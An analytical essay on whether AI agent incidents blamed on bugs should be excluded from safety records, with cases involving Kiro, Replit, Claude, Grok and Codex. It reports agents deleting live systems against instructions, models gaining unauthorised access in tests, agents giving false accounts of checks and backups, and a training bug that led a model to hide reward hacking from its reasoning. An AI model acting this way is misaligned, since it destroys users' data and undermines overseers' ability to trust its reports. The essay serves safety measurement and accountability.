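# Should failures caused by bugs count against an AI agent's safety record?

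## What a safety record counts and what it means to blame a bug

An AI agent is a language model together with the software, tools and permissions that let it take actions such as editing files, running commands, issuing refunds and buying things. The scaffold, or harness, is the part of that software that feeds the model its inputs, runs its tools and carries out its actions. Agents sometimes do damage. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) mention a Replit coding assistant that deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it, and OpenAI's Operator, which made a purchase its user had not confirmed.

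A safety record measures how often an AI agent has incidents, dividing the number of incidents by a measure of use, such as tasks, hours or miles. After investigating an incident, the company that made or ran the agent may blame a bug, a wrong setting or "unintended behaviour". This attribution may well be right, but it establishes only what caused the incident. Removing the incident from the record because of its cause is a separate decision, called exclusion here, and people who agree on the cause can still disagree about whether to exclude the incident.

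### How a record gets made

A safety record needs a definition of "incident". A broad definition includes any event in which an agent's operation caused harm or could have. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) uses a similar one. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) limits the term to events that do cause harm, directly or indirectly, and laws define it in other ways. If an agent tries to delete a customer's files and fails only because the disk is read-only, that is an incident under the broad definition but not the narrow one.

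A safety record also depends on what counts as one incident. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists as unsolved whether a recurring failure is one incident or many. This choice can affect the count more than anything else. For *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection that relies heavily on press reports, for cases in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found twelve matching entries for 2025. Because some entries cover many conversations, they estimated that the twelve contained between 10,014 and 110,025 instances.

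A safety record needs more than a count of incidents. As Mengesha and colleagues point out, a raw count mixes how readily people report incidents, how much they use the systems, and how often use goes wrong. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study of insurance for AI, finds that AI use is growing substantially faster than recorded incidents, so the total can rise while the rate falls. Its incident index is rough, however, because it combines actual harms, misuse that companies stopped, and lawsuits. To separate these factors, Mengesha and colleagues want every analyst to define in advance who or what is at risk, what exposes them to the harm, which event counts, and over what period. For an agent, the measure might be how many tasks per quarter ended in lost data, out of all those in which the agent could write to a customer's files.

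Good denominators for incident rates are scarce. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) gets self-driving cars' mileage from official California filings, but for deepfake software it has to use a weaker proxy, the number of users who starred the main programs on the code-sharing site GitHub. The choice of period also causes problems, because incidents often reach a database days or months after they happen, which tends to make the latest quarter look better than it was.

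The operator usually compiles an agent's safety record, because it has the logs. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) note in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that the organisation with the fullest information may also have an interest in the result. They conclude that outsiders need to see the definitions and assumptions behind operators' figures, not that the figures are worthless. There is often little for outsiders to see. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* quotes OpenAI conceding that neither it nor the wider AI community has a clear standard for reporting misalignment, meaning behaviour at odds with what a model's makers want. The company is writing its own framework. Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI "misalignment" incidents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that it has also disclosed six cases of unexpected or unauthorised model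 behaviour and promised regular reports.

Publishing more incidents does not by itself produce a rate. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list from METR, which tests AI models, includes cheating attempts that METR's staff picked as the most interesting from a much larger number. Such a list is useful for studying how agents go wrong, but nobody can use it to calculate how often they do.

### Three things a record may describe

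A safety record can describe a model's tendencies, the reliability of the whole agent as deployed, or the conduct of the company that built or ran it. The same incident can count in one of these records and not in another.

Suppose a user types "clear out the project folder but leave the archive", and a fault in the scaffold cuts the message off after "folder". The agent deletes the archive. This is hardly evidence about the model, which followed the only instruction it received, but it is plainly a failure of the agent, which includes the scaffold. Whether it reflects badly on the company depends on facts outside the incident, such as whether anyone had tested long messages or kept a backup. Suppose instead that the scaffold passes on the full message, but the model tries to delete the archive anyway and a permission check blocks it. The user loses nothing and the deployed agent has done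 its job, but anyone studying the model should want a record of the attempt.

Rabanser and colleagues propose a measure that applies to the whole agent. They inject faults such as timeouts and error messages into its tools, with a probability of 0.2, and divide the agent's accuracy under those conditions by its accuracy without them, capping the result at 1. An agent whose accuracy drops from 80% to 60% would score 0.75. Failures caused by broken tools lower the score because the test is partly meant to measure how well the agent copes with them. Most of the models they tested scored close to 1, though they caution that their tests cover only some of the disturbances agents meet in practice.

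A case from 2026 belongs under all three headings. In July, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside computer systems during security tests. A misconfiguration had left the test environments, which a partner had built, connected to the internet. Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures. By the end of August, its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also pointed to two tendencies in the models: reading evidence in whatever way let them carry on, and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. It added that the company had largely relied on a single layer of defence. A fuller assessment from Anthropic later confirmed both tendencies.

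The misconfiguration was real, but it did not excuse the models' behavior. Outsiders working from early accounts could easily have blamed the misconfiguration alone. *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry with an AI-written summary in the OECD's incident monitor, attributes the access to a malfunction caused by misconfigured test environments. If a record of model tendencies excluded misconfigurations, a label like that would have been enough to leave these cases out. The incidents are weaker evidence about the product that customers use, because the models ran without the safeguards that Anthropic ships with its released versions.

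### Bugs, settings, mistakes and "unintended behaviour"

A software bug is code that does not do what its programmers meant. *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes one in Gemini-CLI, Google's coding agent. The model wrote a valid note to go with a code change and put some of the words between backticks, a punctuation mark. The scaffold passed the note to the computer's command shell, which treated those words as a command and dropped them from the text.

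In a misconfiguration, the code works as written but a setting is wrong, such as a network connection that is open when it should be closed or a test agent pointed at live data. An operator's mistake is something a person does, like approving a command without reading it. In practice these categories overlap. *AgentBug-Smith* (2026), which reproduces scaffold bugs automatically, classifies missing login credentials as a "harness bug", though an administrator would probably call that a misconfiguration. An agent could have more access than its task needs because of a bad default or because somebody made a bad decision. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, separates failures of AI systems from failures of the people overseeing them, but warns that the two often occur at the same time.

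"Unintended behaviour" means behaviour the maker did not want, whatever its cause. It can result from a model that fails to follow an instruction, a scaffold that garbles one or an administrator who ticks the wrong box. Nearly every accident is unintended, so a company that excluded incidents on this ground would have very few left to count.

Many failures happen only when the model and the scaffold both contribute, so even a careful attempt to attribute them can be inconclusive. Chen and colleagues studied 255 reports, from four agent projects, of bugs in which scaffold code mishandled a particular model output. Developers merged a fix to the scaffold in 24% of the reports and blamed the model in 15%. In another 46% they joined the discussion but did not settle where the fix belonged, and in the rest no developer took part. Users were much more likely to treat the scaffold as the problem,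 and in 66% they either complained about it or wrote a fix for it themselves.

One of the disputes concerned Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which had overwritten a user's changes to a file without asking. The user suggested that the scaffold check the file's version before each edit. An OpenAI developer replied that they had tried this and that the problem "needs to be addressed at the model level." Under a rule that excludes scaffold bugs, this incident would be excluded if the user decided the cause but counted if the developer did. The sample probably overstates how common such disputes are, since Chen and colleagues kept only reports that had drawn some discussion or a proposed fix. Where to fix a failure is also not quite the same question as what caused it, though the people disagreeing here are the ones who work most closely with the code.

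### An invented record

The example below uses invented agents and figures to show the effect of excluding incidents blamed on bugs. Agents A and B have each completed 20,000 tasks, with one run per task. Engineers blame bugs for five of A's incidents and one of B's.

| Rule | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Count every incident | 12 (0.60 per 1,000 tasks) | 9 (0.45 per 1,000) |
| Leave out incidents blamed on bugs | 7 (0.35 per 1,000) | 8 (0.40 per 1,000) |

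On the all-cause count, which includes every incident whatever its cause, B looks safer. After exclusion A does.

Neither ranking deserves much trust. If the agents were equally safe, each of the 21 incidents would be as likely to fall to A as to B, and a split at least as uneven as 12 to 9 would occur about two times in three. After exclusion the split is 7 to 8, which is as even as 15 incidents allow. Each agent would need roughly 370,000 tasks for a 5% significance test to have an 80% chance of distinguishing true rates of 0.60 and 0.45. For severe car crashes, which are much rarer, Lin and colleagues cite a need for hundreds of millions of miles. A buyer who saw only the ranking would not know how uncertain it was, or that it depended on how six incidents were attributed.

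Suppose all five of A's excluded incidents come from a single bug and, according to the logs, the bug affected 400 runs, 395 of which ended harmlessly. All 400 are the bug's exposure, which here means every run it affected, whether or not the run went wrong. (Mengesha and colleagues use "exposure" more broadly, for the whole opportunity for harm.) Removing only the five failures leaves the other 395 runs in the denominator as ordinary safe use, which credits A for the harmless runs while excusing the failures. Removing all 400 gives 7 incidents in 19,600 runs, or 0.36 per 1,000, provided none of the other seven incidents occurred in those 400 runs.

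The correction is small here, 0.36 instead of 0.35, because the bug touched only one run in fifty. If it had touched 10,000 runs, with the other seven incidents still outside them, removing only the five failures would still give 0.35. Removing every run the bug touched would leave seven incidents in 10,000 runs, or 0.70 per thousand, which is worse than A's 0.60 before any exclusions.

Engineers can remove the whole exposure only if they find it, though, and they mostly open the logs when something has gone wrong. *From Failed Trajectories to Reliable LLM Agents* (2026) describes a tool that starts from the trace of a failed run and works back to the flaw in the scaffold. This is a sensible way to repair software, but it biases a safety record in the agent's favor, because the investigations can only remove incidents from the numerator. A company can therefore improve its record by looking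 harder for bugs behind its failures, with no change in the agent. If B's operator had assigned more engineers and found bugs behind four of B's nine incidents, B's rate would be 0.25 and it would lead again.

Runs that look successful can hide failures. In the reports that Chen and colleagues studied, the most common symptom (108 of 255) was the silent error, in which the agent seems to work normally but gives a wrong result without warning. In one case, Codex gave a fluent account of checks it claimed to have run in a web browser, although the user had never given it access to browser tools and the log showed no such calls. Such a run counts as a success until someone compares the account with the log. The remedy is to examine all successes, or a random sample of them, by the same rules as failures, in the spirit of intention-to-treat analysis in medical trials. Anthropic's first search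 for its security incidents missed a set of transcripts, one of which contained a fourth incident. A later search through hundreds of millions of transcripts found no others as severe.

The case for counting bug-caused failures is that the harm is the same whatever the cause. A customer's deleted files are gone whether the model misread the instruction or the scaffold garbled it. Nobody can use the model without some scaffold, so a failure rate that excludes the scaffold's bugs doesn't measure the safety of any product a customer can buy.

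Defenders of exclusion can answer that people consult a record mainly to predict what an agent will do next. If engineers have repaired A's bug, its five failures should not recur, and a buyer who picks B because of them is relying on outdated information. The case for exclusion is stronger when the fault lies outside the agent. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in a customer-service benchmark because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24, including wrong answer keys. Keeping those tasks would have penalized some agents for correct answers. The case is weaker for a bug in the agent's own scaffold, because it holds only if the repair worked and another bug is no more likely than in a rival's agent. Often only the company with the logs can check the repair, and it has little besides the agent's past bugs to help it predict the next one.

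## The Amazon outage of December 2025: an AI agent's action recorded as user error

In mid-December 2025, an outage hit Cost Explorer, a tool that customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing division, use to track their spending. Two months later, the Financial Times reported that Kiro, a coding agent that Amazon makes and sells, had caused the outage by deleting a system that engineers had let it change. Amazon replied that the cause was user error, not AI. The main difference between the two accounts is which fact is called the cause.

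### What the two sides agree on

The newspaper relied on four people familiar with the outage. According to their account, relayed in The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, engineers allowed Kiro to make certain changes, and the agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment" (the set-up that a service runs on). A 13-hour interruption followed. AWS normally requires a second person to approve such changes, but these engineers did not need one.

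Amazon responded with a public statement blaming "misconfigured access controls", specifically a misconfigured role (a named set of permissions). The disruption affected one service in one of AWS's 39 regions, and no customer had asked about it. According to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, Amazon had also told the newspaper that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" and that it was a "coincidence that AI tools were involved".

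Both sides therefore accept that Cost Explorer went down, that the permissions were too broad and that engineers were using an AI tool at the time. The deletion is less certain. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* notes that Amazon's statement neither confirmed nor denied it. Amazon also called the interruption brief without giving a duration, so the 13-hour figure comes from the newspaper's sources.

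Neither account explains why Kiro's own safety check didn't stop the deletion. AWS told CRN that Kiro asks for authorization before taking any action unless users configure it otherwise (*AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*). Someone may have turned the requests off, or an engineer may have seen the plan to delete the environment and approved it. An engineer who approved the plan would bear much more of the responsibility than one who never saw it.

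The second reported incident is even less clear. The newspaper's sources connected it with Amazon Q Developer, another of the company's coding tools. Amazon first told the paper that the incident had not affected a "customer facing AWS service", then in its public statement called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event had happened in a part of Amazon outside AWS. These statements are compatible if something went wrong in another division, but a reader who saw only the public one would probably conclude that there had been no second incident. An event outside AWS doesn't belong in a record of AWS outages, but which division was using the tool makes no difference to a record of Amazon Q Developer.

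### The case for blaming the permissions

Amazon's main argument is that the same misconfigured role could have caused the same trouble with any developer tool, or with a person typing commands by hand. This argument has considerable merit. Companies restrict permissions because they expect people and programs to make mistakes, and a sensible restriction blocks a bad command and returns an error message. Without that restriction, who makes the first damaging mistake is partly luck. AWS had a worse outage in October 2025, which lasted 15 hours and disrupted services including Snapchat and Venmo. Engadget notes that the company blamed that outage on a bug in its automation software.

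Even the remark about coincidence is more reasonable than it sounds. Engadget reports that Amazon's leadership wanted 80 percent of its target users inside the company to use Kiro every week. A tool used that widely will turn up in many outages it did not cause. Amazon could test this by comparing Kiro's share of all changes to live systems with its share of the changes that led to outages. If Kiro made a third of all changes and a third of the damaging ones, on work of similar difficulty, it would be no more dangerous than the engineers.

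Amazon told the Financial Times that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. This is the relevant comparison, but the company's public statements include no figures for it. If Kiro chose to delete the environment in December, its involvement in that outage was not a coincidence, even if it rarely makes mistakes.

### Changing one thing at a time

One way to test a claim about a shared cause is to imagine the event with only one part changed and ask whether the harm would still have happened. If it would not, that part was a necessary cause.

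If Kiro had been working with the permissions Amazon intended, the system would have refused the deletion, or at least made Kiro wait for someone with the authority to approve it. There would have been no outage unless that person approved the deletion, so Amazon is right that the permissions were a necessary cause.

If the permissions had still been too broad but a fixed script had replaced Kiro, the script would have deleted the environment only if its author had included that step. The comparison with a human engineer is harder. Amazon's argument depends on what an engineer *could* have done, while the test concerns what an engineer *would* have done with the same job. Gizmodo replied at the time that a person could have made the same error, but no person did.

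If most engineers would have chosen a smaller repair, Kiro's choice was also a necessary cause. But deleting and rebuilding may have been the normal fix for that fault, and the trouble may have come from something else, such as a rebuild that took far too long. In that case an engineer would have done the same thing, and Amazon's "not AI" explanation would be much more convincing. The review Amazon circulated internally might settle the question.

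On the Financial Times' account, the possibilities look like this:

| | Kiro makes a smaller repair | Kiro tries to delete the environment |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions as intended | No outage | The system blocks it or a reviewer can |
| Permissions too broad | No outage | Outage |

The outage required both the broad permissions and the agent's decision to delete. The explanation "misconfigured access controls, not AI" is wrong to rule out the agent's decision as a cause just because the permissions were also necessary.

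Suppose permissions are too broad in one task out of 100, an agent chooses a destructive repair in one task out of 1,000, and engineers do so in one out of 10,000. If these are independent, the agent causes an outage once in 100,000 tasks and the engineers once in a million. The same issue could occur with either, but it would occur ten times as often with the agent. Halving the number of bad permissions would halve both rates without changing that ratio. Real figures might favour the agent. The two factors also might not be independent, because an engineer who hands a job to an agent may not watch it closely. The Decoder reports that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the same permissions.

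The test can also clear an agent of blame. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) describes how Alexey Grigorev, an engineer, lost a live website and years of course data while using Anthropic's Claude Code to update the site. Because of a setup mistake on a new laptop, the automation could not distinguish real systems from duplicates that were safe to delete. A fixed clean-up script with the same wrong information would probably have erased the same things, though a careful colleague might have stopped to check. Grigorev, who had no AI product to defend, blamed himself for relying too much on the agent and letting it both plan and carry out the changes. He recovered the data with help from AWS.

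Amazon's next dispute of this kind, in March 2026, is harder to decide. After a series of outages on its retail website, Amazon said that only one had involved AI tools and that even there the cause was "unrelated to AI". An engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool "inferred from an outdated internal wiki". Amazon's wording leaves unclear whether the wiki contained the bad advice or the tool drew a wrong conclusion from an old page. In the first case, the engineer could have found the advice without the tool, so the tool made little difference. In the second, the tool's advice may well have been a necessary cause of the outage.

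The written record of those outages also changed. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that an internal document first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents, and that the reference was removed before the meeting the document was written for. The removal may have been an honest correction. Amazon disputes much of the coverage and says the newspaper corrected some of its claims. Still, a count of incidents involving AI would be lower if based on the final document than on the draft.

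### None, one or at least two

Amazon said AI caused none of its outages in this period, but the Financial Times' sources said it caused at least two. Public databases had to choose between these accounts without seeing Amazon's logs. The two main databases have different entry rules, but both included the December outage despite Amazon's denial.

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* (2026), created in April, states that Kiro "reportedly" deleted and recreated part of the environment. It gives Amazon's denial beside the allegation and includes the company's statement among its five reports. This is a fair way to record a disputed event. An automatic classification on the same page is less careful and lists the main cause only as "AI".

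The OECD's *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool*, another entry with AI-written text in the organisation's monitor, covers at least two outages together and attributes the harm to an AI system malfunction. It mentions Amazon's explanation but rejects it on the ground that the tool's autonomous actions were central. It also wrongly names Kiro as the tool in both outages, although the newspaper's sources named Amazon Q Developer in the second, and calls the changes "unauthorized", although those sources said engineers had allowed them. Including the outage is reasonable, but the malfunction label is based on press coverage and adds no evidence about the cause.

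Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to production, the live systems that customers use, and The Decoder reports that it also added staff training. Peer review is a standard remedy for human mistakes and works for agents too, so these measures can be consistent with the claim of user error, though The Decoder thinks they fit it poorly. They do suggest that the problem was larger than one engineer's mistake. The "user" was an Amazon employee using Amazon's agent on Amazon's own service, with permissions that Amazon controlled, so calling the outage user error shifts the blame from Amazon's product to its staff but keeps it within the company.

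### Replit's deletion of a live database

Replit, whose platform lets people build software by describing what they want to an AI agent, faced a similar choice in July 2025 and responded very differently. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, had spent nine days building an app with Replit's agent. By SaaStr's account, the agent then deleted a production database with 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles. Lemkin had declared a freeze on changes and repeated the instruction eleven times in capital letters. The agent told him he could not restore the data, but Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered it himself.

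Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the company's agent had deleted production data while working in development and that this was "Unacceptable and should never be possible". NDTV quotes his promise of a refund and an investigation into exactly what had happened. Masad did not blame the customer, though he could have. The customer had let the agent work for days on an app holding real business data, and The Stack was scornful of how readily he believed the agent about the backups.

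With this, Replit accepted that its product had failed, and it mainly repaired the software around the model. Replit's apps had used a single database for both testing and live data, so an experiment could destroy a customer's records. The company began giving each app separate databases, a change that Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* describes as a beta release. Masad also announced a mode for planning without changing the code. He said the agent had made the false statement about backups because it lacked access to "the proper internal docs", and that a fix was coming, according to TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*. SFist (2025) reports that Replit attributed the same statement to "hallucination", the usual term for a model presenting false information as fact.

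Much as in the Financial Times' account of Kiro, the agent's behavior and the database setup both contributed to the loss. If the test and live databases had been separate, the agent would still have ignored the freeze and might have wiped some test data, but the live records would have survived. A human contractor who had received eleven warnings would very probably not have deleted the records, even with a single database. Masad could have described the loss as a database configuration problem that might affect any tool, which would have been as true as Amazon's version.

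The databases treated the two cases alike. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1152* has the same automatic classification as the Kiro entry, with AI as the main cause, although Replit accepted the failure and Amazon denied it. The OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) attributes the harm to "malfunction and misuse" and wrongly describes the data loss as permanent, since Lemkin got the data back.

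### Model, agent and operator

The Kiro outage is weak evidence about a model's tendencies. The public has one quoted phrase from unnamed sources, but not the instructions Kiro received or the commands it ran. If the engineers asked for a clean rebuild, the deletion may have been part of what they requested. The Replit case is better evidence, because Lemkin described explicit instructions and posted what appeared to be screenshots of the conversation. The Replit agent's explanation that it "panicked" on seeing empty results deserves little weight, because a language model asked why it did something will give a plausible answer whether or not that answer describes the actual cause. Missing documentation only partly excuses the false statement about backups, since the agent could have said it didn't know.

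Both incidents belong in the safety record of the agent as deployed, including its permissions, but they are less useful for predicting what will happen to the next customer. A company that buys Kiro will inherit neither Amazon's faulty role nor its new peer review. Amazon's statements mention no change to how Kiro chooses between a small repair and a destructive one. If Kiro tends to choose the destructive one, buyers get that tendency with the product. Recording the outage as user error would leave out this possible tendency, which is what a buyer has most reason to ask about.

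Replit's repair changes the prediction more, because sharing a single database between development and production had exposed every app that used a database. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent now edits a development database, and each published app has its own production database. But publishing applies structural changes made in development, including deleted columns and tables, to the production database. An agent's mistake can therefore still reach customers' data, although a person now has to publish the app first.

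Both companies also bear some responsibility as organisations. If the newspaper's sources are right, Amazon let engineers change a live system through an agent without a second approval. Replit, which advertised itself as "the safest place for vibe coding", used the same database for test and live versions by default, and SaaStr says Replit's architecture gave Lemkin no way to enforce a freeze except by asking the agent. Lemkin bears less responsibility. He trusted an agent with data he cared about, but he had never imagined that the two versions shared a database. People who test military equipment have rules for deciding whether an operator's error counts against the machine, whereas Amazon made that decision after the outage, about a product it was selling.

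## Grok in 2025: harmful posts blamed on code and prompts around the model

Amazon blamed the Kiro outage on permissions. Earlier in 2025, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had twice blamed offensive posts by its chatbot Grok on the bot's instructions. Grok reads threads on the social network X and posts its own replies, so it counts as a simple agent. Its instructions come from a system prompt, which the operator writes and the scaffold places before the model's other input. By editing this prompt, the operator can change the bot's behaviour immediately without changing the model.

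### The May and July episodes

For a few hours on 14 May 2025, Grok kept bringing up false claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, including a baseball podcast's request for a player's statistics. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) quotes xAI's statement that somebody had made "an unauthorized modification" to the prompt at about 3:15 that morning, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports that the company said the change had bypassed its code review and promised extra checks on employees who edit the prompt. xAI also published Grok's prompts on GitHub.

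The code presumably passed on the words it was given, so this wasn't a software bug. The explanation also may not cover everything Grok posted that week. Grok had also questioned the number of people killed in the Holocaust, and The Decoder (2025) noted that xAI had not said whether the same change was responsible. If it wasn't, undoing the change fixed only one of two faults.

In a second, worse episode on 8 July, Grok praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised and traced the posts to an update, made at about 11 p.m. Pacific time the night before, to code that prepares what the model will read. The update brought back discarded instructions and stayed live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. xAI then removed the old code, restructured the system and said it was publishing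 the new prompt. In its apology, quoted in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), xAI described the cause as "independent of the underlying language model that powers @grok".

xAI also identified three lines in the instructions as the culprits, in a post that the programmer Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to understand the tone and context of a post and reflect them in its response, and the last told it to reply "just like a human" and be engaging. The company found these lines through ablations, experiments that remove one part of a system at a time to see what changes. It concluded that they had made Grok put engaging the user ahead of its "core values" and echo hateful posts from earlier in a thread.

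### What "independent of the underlying language model" establishes

xAI's ablations varied the instructions and kept the model the same. If the offensive replies stop when the three lines are gone, the lines were a necessary cause, and there is no obvious reason to doubt xAI about that. Its statement also has a practical use. A developer who builds a different product on the same model, with a different prompt, would not have received the July update and can reasonably treat those 16 hours as somebody else's outage.

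But how a model responds to bad instructions is also a property of the model. None of the three lines mentions Hitler or Jews. A new employee given much the same advice for running a company's social media account would probably post some tasteless jokes. Whatever went beyond that in Grok's posts must have come from what users posted, from the model, or from both. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, said in Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) that the posts did not surprise him, because developers initially train such models on unfiltered text from the internet. In his view, the changes to Grok encouraged it to reproduce toxic material, which implies that the model had already learned it. Musk said on 9 July that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". That describes a tendency, which could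 have come from the three lines or from training.

The May episode is much weaker evidence about the model, because the prompt directed Grok to give a particular response on a particular topic, and Grok did. Most models that follow their operator's instructions would probably have done something similar, although a better one might have kept the topic out of a reply about baseball.

To find out how much the model contributed in July, someone would have to reverse xAI's experiment by keeping the instructions fixed and changing the model. The test would run the July prompt on Grok and several other companies' models, using the same threads from X, and repeat each thread many times because a model's answers vary. Raters should not know which model wrote each reply. The test should also call the models directly, because a filter in a rival company's product could block a hateful reply its model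 had written.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the July prompt raises Grok's rate of hateful replies from 1 in 10,000 to 200 in 10,000. If it also raises the other models' rates from about 1 to about 200, the prompt is enough to explain the episode and xAI's phrase is fair. If their rates rise only to 5 in 10,000, most of Grok's increase depends on something about its model, and a record of that model's tendencies should include it. Testing older versions of Grok would also show whether the weakness was new.

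xAI could object that every model misbehaves under some prompt, and that operators want models they can steer. A novelist needs a model that will write a convincing fascist. This is a good reason not to judge a model by its response to one bad prompt, particularly one that somebody wrote to cause trouble. It is a less convincing defence here, because the July lines came from the operator itself and were of a kind that operators might well write again. A fairer test would use a range of careless but plausible prompts and report how often each model turns hateful under them.

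Both episodes would belong in the safety record of Grok as deployed, whatever that test found, because the deployed system includes the prompt and the code that assembles it. To calculate a rate of harmful posts for the 16 hours, xAI would need to count all the replies Grok posted under the faulty instructions.

### Anthropic's three infrastructure bugs

Sometimes we can learn almost nothing about a model from a fault in the systems around it. In August and early September 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude complained that its answers had got worse, and some suspected the company of quietly cutting quality to save computing power. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) denies this and attributes the complaints to "infrastructure bugs alone".

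The first bug, introduced on 5 August, sent some requests for the Claude Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer inputs. It initially affected about 0.8% of that model's requests. A routine change on 29 August to how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers increased that share, which peaked at 16% on 31 August. The second bug was a wrong setting on some servers that made the software occasionally favour very unlikely tokens (the words or pieces of words a model produces one at a time). This put Thai or Chinese characters in some English answers and syntax errors in some code.

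The third, subtler bug affected how tokens were chosen. At each step a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and other software picks from the likeliest. Parts of that software calculated at different levels of numerical precision, so they could rank different tokens as likeliest, and sometimes the best candidate was dropped from the list. Anthropic had added a workaround for a related problem in December 2024. Its engineers removed the workaround in late August 2025 because they believed they had fixed the underlying cause, but removing it exposed a deeper bug that it had been hiding.

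Users could not distinguish these bugs from a worse model, because they saw only the text. Language models normally choose their words partly at random, so a prompt can work once and fail the next time even without a bug. The bugs also had different symptoms on different hardware, so the complaints seemed contradictory. Anthropic's benchmarks and safety evaluations missed the decline too, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The company's privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. Complaints jumped on 29 August, but nobody immediately connected them with that day's traffic change. Anthropic has since developed more sensitive tests and said it would run them continuously on the systems that customers use.

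The size of the problem depends heavily on whether one counts requests or users. Anthropic said on its status page, in a note that Willison copied, that the first bug had affected "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests. That may be fair for the month as a whole, but about 30% of the people using Claude Code, its coding agent, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. A small share of misrouted requests can still affect many heavy users. If 0.8% of messages were misrouted at random, someone who sent 45 would have about a 30% chance of being affected. In practice, follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so the errors were not random, and some users had problems for a whole conversation while others noticed nothing.

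It is reasonable to exclude these failures from a record of the model's tendencies. Grok's July bug changed what the model read, so its replies still showed how the model handles such instructions. But when Anthropic's software dropped the most likely token, the resulting text was not a good sample of what the model would normally write. Complaints from customers on other platforms can help check Anthropic's explanation. The routing bug affected fewer than 0.0004% of requests on Google's cloud service, and the other two bugs did not reach outside platforms. If customers there had complained just as much, the three bugs could not have been the only cause.

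Even so, Anthropic could not have removed every affected run from the record. Server logs should show which requests went to the wrong place, but the token-selection bug appeared and disappeared depending on unrelated operations. Anthropic confirmed the bug in Claude Haiku 3.5 and thought it had probably affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3. It had not reproduced the bug in Sonnet 4, but reversed the change there as a precaution. All three bugs still count in a record of Claude as deployed.

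### Bugs that train the model

A bug in training is different because it can change the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes such a bug in a Google training run. A penalty for reward hacking accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning, the notes a model produces while working towards an answer. Reward hacking means scoring well on a training task without doing what its designers wanted, such as by writing code that passes the tests but doesn't solve the problem.

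The penalty gave the model a reason to stop mentioning shortcuts, but not necessarily to stop taking them. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's full safety report. During training, solution features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common, while words associated with it became 61% less common in the reasoning. The share of hacks the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer took the reasoning into account, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This comparison is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions, though Google analysed only a small run that was not part of any released model.

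The bug affected the model's behaviour and also made its notes less reliable as evidence for a safety record. As a rough calculation, suppose the 26% rise was in the number of hacks, and that there were 100 at the start. About 11 of those were silent, meaning the model's reasoning didn't mention them, and 89 were open. By the end there would be 126, with about 46 silent and 80 open. Someone who counted only the open hacks would report a 10% improvement, although the total had risen by 26%.

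With a bug in the scaffold, engineers can fix the code and the next run is free of it. Fixing training code does nothing to a model that has already learned from it. Training proceeds in many small steps, and in its simplest form each step follows the rule

new weights = old weights − step size × gradient,

where the gradient gives the direction in which the training error rises fastest at the old weights. A faulty penalty alters the gradient and so the new weights. The next gradient then depends on those altered weights, and so on until training ends. The finished model is therefore not a clean model plus a separate piece that the bug contributed, and there is nothing to subtract.

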